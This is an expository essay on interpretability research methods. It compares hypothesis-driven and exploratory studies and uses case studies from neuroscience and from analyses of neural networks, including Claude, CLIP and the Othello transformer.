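Platt suggested asking anyone who proposes a hypothesis what experiment could disprove it, and anyone who proposes an experiment what hypothesis it could disprove. A prediction made in advance can still do badly on this test. If a researcher predicts only that silencing an attention head will change a model's output, she will probably be right, but most people with a different theory of what the head does would make the same prediction.

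Choosing experiments that rule out several explanations at once can save a lot of time when experiments are slow. Suppose there are eight equally plausible explanations of some behaviour. Testing them one at a time may take seven experiments, while three are enough if each rules out half of the remaining explanations. At six months per experiment, three experiments take a year and a half and seven take three and a half years. An interpretability researcher whose experiments take seconds gains much less, although she may still save hours of interpreting results that could not have distinguished between the explanations.

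### Motor planning in mice

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied how a mouse's brain maintains a plan. The mouse receives a cue to lick left or right, but has to wait before responding. During this delay, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), an area near the front of each hemisphere, show preparatory activity, a pattern of firing that predicts the coming movement. The cue has already ended, so something in the brain must be maintaining this activity.

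Computer models can maintain activity through positive feedback, in which neurons keep exciting one another, but this feedback can also make the models sensitive to disturbances. Li and colleagues tested how well real preparatory activity withstands a disturbance by using light to silence ALM briefly in one or both hemispheres and recording what happened afterwards.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this experiment to illustrate how interventions can separate three rival accounts. Each hemisphere might maintain its own activity, both might hold the plan so that one can restore the other, or the two might depend on each other.

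| Account | After silencing one hemisphere | After silencing both |
|---|---|---|
| Each hemisphere maintains only its own activity | The silenced side does not recover | Neither side recovers |
| Each can hold the plan and restore the other | The silenced side recovers | Neither side recovers |
| Each needs the other to hold the plan | Both sides lose the plan | Neither side recovers |
| **Observed** | **The silenced side quickly recovered** | **No recovery by the end of the delay** |

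The quick recovery after one-sided silencing fits only the account in which one hemisphere can restore the other. Silencing both hemispheres tested whether another part of the brain holds the plan independently and sends it back to ALM, in which case the activity should have returned. It could not distinguish among the three accounts, because they all predict the same result. Li and colleagues also cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain preparatory activity without the other.

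Silencing one region at a time could have been misleading here, because one region might back up another, as some attention heads do. A researcher who suspects such a backup can silence both regions together instead of trying every pair in the brain.

Hu and colleagues drew up their comparison ten years after the original experiment, and it may be tidier than the reasoning behind that experiment. Li and colleagues presented the work as a test of how robust the activity is. The results still distinguish between the accounts, because each prediction follows from its account regardless of when it was written down.

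### Interchange interventions

Interpretability researchers can reason in the same way by writing down an algorithm that a network might use, then testing whether parts of the network behave like the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the theory in *Causal Abstraction*. The main test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the researcher first predicts the network's exact output.

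Suppose a network takes three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. She writes down a candidate algorithm. It first computes S = a + b, then outputs S + c.
2. She matches the variable S to a part of the network, a group of units called X.
3. She picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), with the sum 6, and a source input, (4, 6, 9), with the sum 19.
4. She makes the swap in the algorithm. S is 10 on the source input and c is 3 on the base input, so the output should be 13.
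5. She makes the swap in the network. She runs it on the source input, saves the activations of X, then runs it on the base input with the saved activations in place.

An output of 13 would be the wrong answer for both inputs, so the network is unlikely to produce it unless X carries what the hypothesis says. Rival hypotheses about X predict other numbers:

| What X stores | Output after the swap |
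|---|---|
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The whole sum | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

One swap could match by luck, so the researcher repeats the test on many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network agrees with the algorithm. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. A program can test them all, so this hypothesis-driven experiment is also high-throughput.

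Even with a perfect score, X might hold a and b separately, with the addition happening later, because every swap would still give the same output. To check, the researcher could compare the activations of X on inputs with the same sum, such as 4 + 6 and 5 + 5. If the activations are always identical, X contains only the sum.

She may also not know where in the network to look for S. Distributed alignment search trains a program to find the directions in activation space that behave most like a chosen variable. She still fixes her hypothesized algorithm in advance, but its location comes from the data and needs a confirmatory test.

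*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that tests a hypothesis by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that its component X depends only on a + b. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces X's activation with the one from (0, 3, 8). Since a + b is 3 in both cases, the output should remain 6. If X actually stored b + c, the output would change to 12. She makes such swaps throughout the network, and in the parts she considers irrelevant, she uses activations from randomly chosen inputs. The more of the network's performance is preserved, the stronger the support for the hypothesis.

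An interchange intervention requires an algorithm that predicts a specific new output, while causal scrubbing requires only a statement of which inputs each part of the network should treat alike. This makes causal scrubbing easier to apply to hypotheses that are not full algorithms, but it also lets vague hypotheses pass more easily. For example, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere permits no swaps between different inputs, so the network's performance cannot fall.

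### Millière and Buckner's argument for interventions

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner argue that researchers need hypothesis-driven interventions because the other common kinds of evidence are too weak. A language model may do well on a test because it has memorised the answers, and a probe may succeed by reading information that the model never uses. They compare the probe's success to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. Somebody with the right equipment might manage it, but that would not mean the pond represents the word. They ask whether such methods can ever give evidence strong enough to reject a false hypothesis about a network.

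On one account, an activation pattern must meet three conditions to represent a feature. It must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a task-relevant way, and the model must be able to get the feature wrong. Ordinary probing addresses only the first condition. To show influence, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. She also has to rule out that the model is merely reacting to activations unlike any it met in training.

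Millière and Buckner contrast targeted ablations with the random ones common in early research on neural networks. In a targeted ablation, the researcher disables a unit that she believes has a certain function and checks whether that function is impaired. Researchers who disabled units at random learned that performance usually declines gradually as damage increases, which is useful to know about networks in general but does not explain what any particular unit does.

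Their argument supports using interventions over probes more strongly than it supports fixing the hypothesis first. An exploratory sweep through every attention head also consists of interventions, but it lacks a prediction specific enough to distinguish one function from another. Hu and colleagues want researchers to make such a prediction by stating what operation a component performs, then deriving where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay about the same.

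### Preregistered studies of artificial networks

Two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried preregistration in 2020 and 2021, with reviewers judging proposals before anyone knew the results. In 2026, several researchers used a lighter version, in which they saved their hypotheses and pass marks in a dated file before opening the test data, but no outside reviewer assessed the plan. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) fixed six predictions for each model, with a number that each prediction had to reach, and explained that if you "measure enough things", "something will look like steering".

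Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, asked whether a language model represents the option it is about to reject. The idea came from neuroscience, where Johnson and Redish had reported in 2007 that when a rat reaches a difficult choice point in a maze, activity in its hippocampus can briefly trace the path ahead, sometimes along one route and then another.

Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, small mazes described in text. Each maze has two starting actions, A and B, which lead through separate chains of arbitrarily named states to different rewards. The model answers with one letter. A probe uses the activations from just before the answer to predict which of six candidates is the second state on the rejected route. The mazes come in pairs in which the rejected route differs but the best choice is the same, and a pair counts as correct only if the probe is right about both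 mazes. Independent random guesses would be correct on 1 pair in 36, or 0.028.

To pass, the probe also had to beat four simpler predictors. One used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations. Sion chose the probe's settings on 4,800 mazes, froze them, and opened a sealed set of another 4,800 once. On the 293 pairs that qualified, the probe scored 0.020 (about 6 pairs) and the text-based predictor scored 0.195 (about 57). The probe beat only one of the four predictors, so the main hypothesis failed.

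Sion had reason to expect this, because on the development mazes the probe had scored 0.030 and the text-based predictor 0.156. The sealed test therefore added little about how good the probe was. Mainly, it prevented Sion from choosing a more flattering result afterwards from the hundreds of probe settings the search had covered.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) reports three preregistered studies of small networks trained on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow. Two of the studies concern enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid rotates.

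| Prediction | Main requirement set in advance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network that learns to predict the flow organises its activations around physical quantities | Clear gains over an untrained network on three of five quantities, one of them a specified measure of vortex structure | Three gains, but not on the specified measure | Not supported |
| Networks that redraw the flow make enstrophy prominent in their activations, and an extra training penalty reduces this | Prominence of at least 0.70, falling by at least 0.20, in both types of network | Prominence of 0.86 and 0.80, falling by 0.34 and 0.15 | Partially supported |
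| A new design provides separate controls for the strength of the flow and its spatial pattern | Both controls work in at least four of five new networks | Three of five | Partially supported |

In the first study, dropping the specified measure would have changed the verdict to "partially supported". But a network trained on invented dynamics instead of real fluid physics would also have met that relaxed standard. Modgil had included the measure from the start so that general improvements would not count as knowledge of the flow's structure.

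The second study's hypotheses came from exploring an unplanned result of the first. In the type of network that fell short, the exploratory networks would have passed on the sealed data, with a fall of 0.26, but newly trained networks did not pass. The third study's design worked in all three exploratory networks and then in three of the five new ones. With so few networks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

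In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) asked whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another open model, represents "next" and "previous" in a form that carries over from numbers to letters. Shan took the model's activations when it was asked for the number before 3 and subtracted its activations when it was asked for the number after 3. If the difference represents the switch from "next" to "previous", adding it to the model's activations when it is asked for the letter after "i" should move the answer from "j" towards "h".

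Shan fixed a list of 36 such transfers, which varied the notation, the operations and the wording. Only the switch from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, in one of the two wordings, passed in both the first set of data and a separate confirmation set. Its p-value was 0.007 after correction for the 36 candidates. Most of the other 35 never reached the intervention, because the model could not do the underlying task reliably enough. Only six qualified in the confirmation set. The successful intervention moved the model about 55% of the way to the new answer, but the difference for a wrong operation still moved it about 29% of the way, so part of the effect may have nothing to do with "next" and "previous".

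Written predictions can also change how a researcher interprets a score. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the researchers predicted how well function vectors would work in six models. A function vector is a direction computed from a model's activations on examples of a task. Adding it to the model's activations on a new input can make the model perform the task. The researchers included capitalising a word as a task on which they expected the method to fail, and predicted a score of at most 0.05, but the average was 0.47. This would have looked like a middling success if they had not made a prediction that forced them to admit they had misjudged which tasks the method could handle. They then adopted a single threshold for including tasks in the later analysis, instead of relabelling tasks as easy or hard after the fact.

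Researchers have also preregistered studies of models' behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, nine of thirteen results on the test data matched what had been specified in advance. One advantage fell from 0.22 on the development data to −0.01 on the test data.

### How much weight these studies can bear

All of these are preprints. Sion, Modgil and Shan each worked alone, on one language model or one family of small networks. Each study is reasonable evidence that a particular method passed or failed a particular test, but weak evidence about neural networks in general. Sion says explicitly that the failed test concerns one probe and does not show that Gemma lacks a representation of the rejected route.

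The form of registration matters too. Sion and Modgil published their records, so readers can check what was fixed and when. Shan kept a private record, and *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) calls a prediction "registered" if it was recorded internally before the run. Readers have to take such records largely on trust. Even a public record may omit earlier attempts that went badly if the author controls it.

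Shan repeated the successful intervention with different software and got the same estimates, which makes a programming error less likely. But the repeat used the same model and inputs, so it was not an independent replication. In Modgil's project, an AI coding agent drafted the preregistrations, which Modgil approved, and wrote and ran the code. Using an agent this way makes it easier for one person to follow careful procedures, but it also leaves more for an outside group to check.

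A single label, exploratory or confirmatory, is often too coarse for a whole paper. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis separately. Some were fully preregistered. Others came from later ideas, but the researchers wrote down how they would interpret the result before running the analysis. A later idea tested this way is still less convincing than a preregistered one, but it can fail the test, unlike an explanation invented after the result is known.

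### Questions nobody thought to ask

The main objection to starting with a hypothesis is that a study can then answer only the question its author thought of. In research on motor planning, for example, the three accounts of preparatory activity concern only how each hemisphere of ALM affects its own activity and the other's, but ALM also exchanges signals with the cerebellum.

In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* (2019), researchers briefly disturbed the cerebellum on both sides, and activity in ALM still recovered. But in *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* (2023), researchers briefly disturbed and recorded from the regions of the cerebellum that communicate with ALM. Activity in those regions stopped differing between left and right licks, and the difference did not return during the delay. The researchers concluded that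 cells there are needed to maintain preparatory activity. The mice in the two studies performed different tasks, which may partly explain the disagreement.

If the plan does depend on a loop between ALM and the cerebellum, silencing both hemispheres of ALM would not have revealed it, because this would also have stopped the loop. Li and colleagues' results could all be correct and still leave out part of the mechanism. The later researchers could look for the loop without an exhaustive search because they stated the hypothesis that it maintains the activity and designed a disturbance to test it.

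A precise prediction can also show that the list of hypotheses is incomplete. If the network that adds three digits outputs 11 after the swap, every hypothesis in the table is wrong, and the researcher knows she has to think of another. If she had predicted only that the output would change, she would have counted 11 as a success.

Sion's failed test redirected the research in this way. The information might not have been in the activations, or the probe might have been unable to read it. Sion explored the development data and found that the probe could not reliably identify even states on the chosen route that the prompt named explicitly. The probe had been comparing the model's activations with a representation of each name taken out of context. A new probe, which used the activations from the point where the model read each name in the maze, scored up to about 0.69 on pairs.

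That looked like a success until Sion noticed a flaw in the task. Only two states lie two steps into each maze, one on each route, so anyone who can identify the chosen one can deduce the other. A predictor that did this scored 0.82. A high score on the original task therefore could not show that the model represented the rejected route separately.

Sion then built mazes in which the rejected route divides, with one continuation leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Swapping part of two lines in the prompt reverses which continuation leads to the reward without affecting the chosen route. Sion would interpret a failure only if the probe could identify a state on the chosen route from twelve candidates at least 80% of the time, and it did so 89% of the time. The probe also identified the chosen route's continuation 76% of the time. For the rejected route it was right 52% of the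 time, which is compatible with guessing, since a guess would be right half the time.

When the altered lines came earlier in the prompt, the figure rose to 70%, but the model's activations for the candidate names could then differ between the two mazes and help the probe. Sion labelled all these results exploratory and decided against another sealed test, because even with 600 new sets of mazes, the test would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed.

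Exploration contributed more than preregistration in this second stage, since Sion found both the probe's weakness and the flaw in the task by trying many analyses on data already seen. The poor development scores could have prompted the same diagnosis without a sealed test. Preregistration still helped, because it kept Sion from presenting the later score of 0.69 as the answer to the original question.

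## Surprising findings in artificial networks

A result is surprising only if somebody expected a different one. In a preregistered study, the researcher has written the expectation down. Exploratory researchers also have expectations, but they often mention them only after a result has contradicted them, so readers have to trust the researchers' memory of how confident they were. Some expectations are tacit. A researcher can be surprised that a network doesn't add numbers the way schoolchildren do, even without having predicted that it would.

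### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one token at a time, so Anthropic guessed that it would improvise most of the second line of a rhyming couplet and look for a rhyme only at the end. The company wrote that it "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". It expected a graph with two parallel paths to the last word, one for meaning and one for rhyme.

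Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They built an attribution graph for the word "rabbit" and found that important features were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the earlier word "like", which introduces the comparison.

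When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the line ended in "green" and made sense but did not rhyme. These changes affected the last word only when the researchers made them at the line break. The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

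Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. The interventions are good evidence that the model can write towards a chosen word, but they do not show how often it does so without intervention.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found planning again in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a different method. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the word "fight" was prominent in the model's activations before the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word also affected the word before it. However, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations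 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Nanda reports that the poetry experiment failed on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He thinks a mistake in the attempt or the model's weaker abilities could explain this.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already found signs of planning in language models. Their result contradicted their own expectation more clearly than the field's.

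### Adding by two routes at once

Anthropic's attribution graph showed that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activating a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. Anthropic had considered two different possibilities, that Claude had memorised a huge table of sums or that it used the longhand method with carrying.

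To find out what each feature does, Lindsey and colleagues plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959 gives that year, 1995, and involves the same last digits. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence for the feature's role, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 and few other accounts of the feature would predict that year.

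When asked how it had got 95, the model's answer was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to do arithmetic through a separate process. Their evidence is one exchange about one sum, and it holds only if the graph didn't miss a carrying step.

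The two paths were less novel than the mistaken explanation. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already described a similar split in an older model, where some components approximate the size of the answer and others compute properties such as whether it is even.

### Declining to answer by default

Lindsey and colleagues found that, roughly, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions unless something signals that it can. Anthropic calls the result counter-intuitive. Training a language model to predict text rewards plausible guesses, so one might expect a chatbot to answer by default.

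The researchers asked the model which sport the basketball player Michael Jordan plays, and compared this with the same question about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Some "can't answer" features appear to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Jordan's name activates features for familiar people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. With Batkin's name, the "can't answer" features stay active, so the model responds that it cannot find a record of him.

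Increasing the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Reducing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, although the proposed circuit implies that it should be. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

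The partial circuit still helps to explain some of the model's false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Recognising a name can apparently switch off the default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the answer.

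Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features for known and unknown names in other models and shown that these features affect whether a model answers. The new finding was that the model declines by default. This default probably comes from the later training that turns the model into an assistant. Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

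### Units that respond to both pictures and words

Some units in CLIP, an image-and-text model, respond to one subject in very different forms, whereas the car detector in InceptionV1 responds to things that look alike. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that one CLIP unit responds to a photograph of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and an image of the written word "spider". Neuroscientists had described similar cells in the human brain, but few people had expected one in an image network.

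Goh and colleagues used CLIP's weights to predict a mistake. A unit that responds to money was strongly connected to the category "piggy bank", so dollar signs might mislead the classifier. When they placed dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified the photograph as a piggy bank. The paper label on the apple misled CLIP in a similar way.

Because these experiments changed the picture rather than the unit, they showed that writing in a picture can make CLIP misidentify the object shown, but left it less clear whether shared units for words and pictures are the reason. In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle and colleagues (2022) found that a misleading word disrupted CLIP just as much when its meaning had nothing to do with the picture. They argued that CLIP does not share meanings between written words and images in the way people do. In *Disentangling Visual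 and Written Concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) separated much of the model's ability to read from its ability to recognise objects.

### Adding numbers on a circle

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer trained to add numbers as on a clock, where 7 + 8 is 3, but with 113 numbers instead of 12. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on such tasks first memorise the examples they have seen, and much later begin quite suddenly to get new ones right, but nobody had a good account of what the networks learned. Nanda and colleagues noticed wave-like patterns in their network's weights and activations, and worked out its algorithm from them.

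The algorithm treats each number as an angle. With twelve numbers it would go as follows:

1. Convert 7 and 8 to 210° and 240°, and represent each by its cosine and sine.
2. Combine them with the rules cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0 and 1, which correspond to 90°, or 3 o'clock.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 90°. The score is 1 for 3, about 0.87 for 2 and 4, and lower for the rest.

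With 113 numbers on one circle, the scores of the right answer and its neighbours would differ by less than 0.002. The network avoids this by using several frequencies, with the numbers wrapping around the circle a different number of times at each one. It adds up the scores, and only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

When the researchers removed the activity at these frequencies, the network lost its ability to solve new examples. Removing other frequencies did not reduce this ability. They also found that the algorithm had been developing gradually while the network was still failing on new examples. The sudden improvement came when the network discarded the answers it had memorised.

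*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later showed that small changes to a network's design or starting weights can make it learn a different algorithm for the same task, or several at once. Nanda and colleagues had correctly explained their network, but their explanation does not apply to every network trained on the task. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reported that some mid-sized language models also represent numbers partly as positions on circles, and combine them in a similar way.

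### The Othello network and the wrong labels

A transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello can learn to predict further legal moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether it does this by keeping track of the board or by relying on statistical regularities in the lists. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it, so the lists do not directly show what is on each square.

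The researchers trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compare weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about roughly a fifth of the squares. Nonlinear probes, which are themselves small networks, were wrong about fewer than 2%. A nonlinear probe could have computed some of the answer on its own, so the researchers also edited the activations until the probe's output matched a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even for boards that could never occur in a real game.

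This supported the idea of an internal board, but counted against many interpretability researchers' expectation that networks represent features as directions, which a linear probe should have found. Nanda predicted that a linear code existed despite the first result. He trained separate linear probes on positions with black to move and positions with white to move, and found that the directions for black and white were swapped between the two probes. The network makes the moves for both sides, so it represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) also changed the model's predictions by moving its activations along these directions.

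The original labels had made the problem harder. A disc is black when either black is to move or the disc belongs to the opponent, but not both. No weighted sum of these two facts gives the right answer in all four cases. The small network with units A and B solved this same task earlier.

Later research confirmed that the linear code exists. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) reports that the network computes this code with many local rules, each suited to particular patterns of moves, instead of one compact procedure for updating the board.

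### Selective units that were no more important

Neuroscientists and AI researchers have often concentrated on units with an obvious preference, such as one that responds strongly to cats. It seems reasonable to expect these units to matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, using a measure adapted from neuroscience:

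selectivity = (mean activation for the preferred class − mean activation for all other classes) ÷ (sum of the two means).

A unit whose activity averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, while one that averages 5 for both has a selectivity of 0. Researchers ablated units in image classifiers and found that the selective ones were no more important to overall accuracy than units whose activity was hard to interpret.

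However, overall accuracy can hide a unit's specialised role. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, complete failure on one class lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a selective unit could severely reduce accuracy on a few classes with little effect on overall accuracy. Single ablations can also understate a unit's importance if other units compensate.

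In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) adjusted training to make units more or less selective. In one network they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, while increasing it made performance worse. Networks therefore do not seem to need as much selectivity as they normally develop. This undermines the practice of studying selective units first because they are easy to understand, although it does not show that those units do nothing.

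### Emotion concepts in Claude

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 used ideas from psychology and neuroscience. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) present the idea of emotion representations as coming before the data. Language models sometimes write as if they were enthusiastic or frustrated, and a model can predict human writing more easily if it represents what people feel. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that models may naturally develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

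The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions in which the activations vary on emotionally neutral text. The result was one "emotion vector" for each word.

If these vectors influence behaviour, they should affect what the model prefers. The researchers had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the type of rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

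The researchers then added a vector to the model's activations while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, the model would choose an activity 212 points ahead of another about 77% of the time. Across 35 vectors, the effects closely followed the correlations measured beforehand between the vectors and the model's preferences (r = 0.85). This experiment tested whether the vectors affect those preferences, which the correlations alone could not show.

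The results supported the main hypothesis. A less expected finding was that no persistent activity corresponded to a mood of the assistant. The emotion vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, including another character's, although the model can retrieve emotional information from earlier positions. The researchers stress that these findings don't imply that the model feels anything.

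### Searching for concepts the model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues started from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain run without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a limited, shared workspace that many other processes can read. People can usually describe conscious information in words, so the researchers looked for representations that Claude could put into words.

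Their method, the Jacobian lens, works out how a small change to the model's state at one layer would affect its final state, at the same position and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J for that layer. If h is the state and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into word scores, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

scores = W × J × h.

The highest-scoring words are those that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. Each word has its own direction. The researchers use the term "J-space" for sparse combinations of these directions, usually of no more than 25.

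In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked for 70% of similar questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and for 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The theory also implies that routine processing should not need the workspace. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, the model identified the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages.

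The researchers also built fuller representations of concepts without using the lens, and split each into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. They swapped each part separately in two experiments. In one, the model thought of an item from a category and then named it. In the other, it answered questions that required an unspoken intermediate step.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest replies | New answer was the likeliest reply |
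|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

Only 6–7% of the variance in the items' representations was inside the J-space. When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the relevant J-space directions in later layers, the remainder's success rate on the questions fell from 28% to 6%. This is stronger evidence than the spider example that the J-space has a special role, because it compares the J-space with other information about the same concept.

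Results were weaker when the researchers tested whether many processes can read one representation. They made the same kind of swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and other topics. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present.

The researchers in this study took their search criterion from the theory, but they present most of the match between the theory and the model as a discovery. They searched for representations that the model could report, then found, "rather surprisingly", that these had the other properties of a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the same order in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, based on conversations with Jack Lindsey, who worked on the study.

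Dehaene and Naccache noted in a draft of their commentary that the study had not shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. The researchers then added an experiment in which they blended the representations of two country names. In early layers, the model's activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled near the representation of one country or the other. This agrees with the theory's prediction, which both groups knew before the result.

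Other parts of the theory fit less well. Loops between brain regions keep information in the human workspace, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each word-piece. About 25 of the lens's directions are active at once, compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. Later analyses suggested that these directions amount to only about six coherent ideas.

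Nanda finds the evidence for a shared space of intermediate results convincing and says he already suspected such a space existed. He is more cautious about the comparison with the brain, since it is easy to read too much into "post-hoc analysis". His group reproduced the core findings on Qwen, but the effect on verbal reports was weak and the arithmetic experiment failed. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so a simpler explanation remained possible for that model.

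While replicating the study, Nanda's group unexpectedly found that Chinese word-pieces meaning "what does this mean" scored highly at the ends of lines of verse and in other ambiguous text. When the group suppressed the corresponding directions, the model recognised puns and continued rhymes less often. Nanda calls these results preliminary, and the group chose its prompts by hand because they activated the directions strongly.

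### Unexpected mechanisms and failed predictions

The exploratory studies mostly found particular objects or algorithms. Before Nanda and colleagues looked at their network's weights, for example, hardly anyone would have thought to test whether it added numbers by rotating them around several circles. Plausible hypotheses would probably have included memorisation and some version of ordinary arithmetic. However, such a discovery may apply only to one network or a few prompts.

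The hypothesis-driven studies more often corrected a belief that researchers were relying on in other work. The results on selective units matter to anyone who chooses which units to study by how easy they are to interpret. The first linear probes of the Othello network appeared to refute the idea that networks represent features as directions, but later probes showed that the first had used the wrong labels. Nanda's prior commitment to this idea gave him more reason to keep looking after the first probes failed.

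Several cases combine hypothesis-driven and data-driven work. The rhyme study began with a definite prediction, but the researchers used a largely exploratory method to find where the plan was. Morcos and colleagues tested a general belief by ablating large numbers of units. In the Othello research, theory suggested that a linear code existed, and researchers found what it encoded by comparing probes. In the workspace study, the researchers noticed the unexplained word "elephant" in the lens's output, guessed that the model could report such words if asked, and tested the guess by adding other words.

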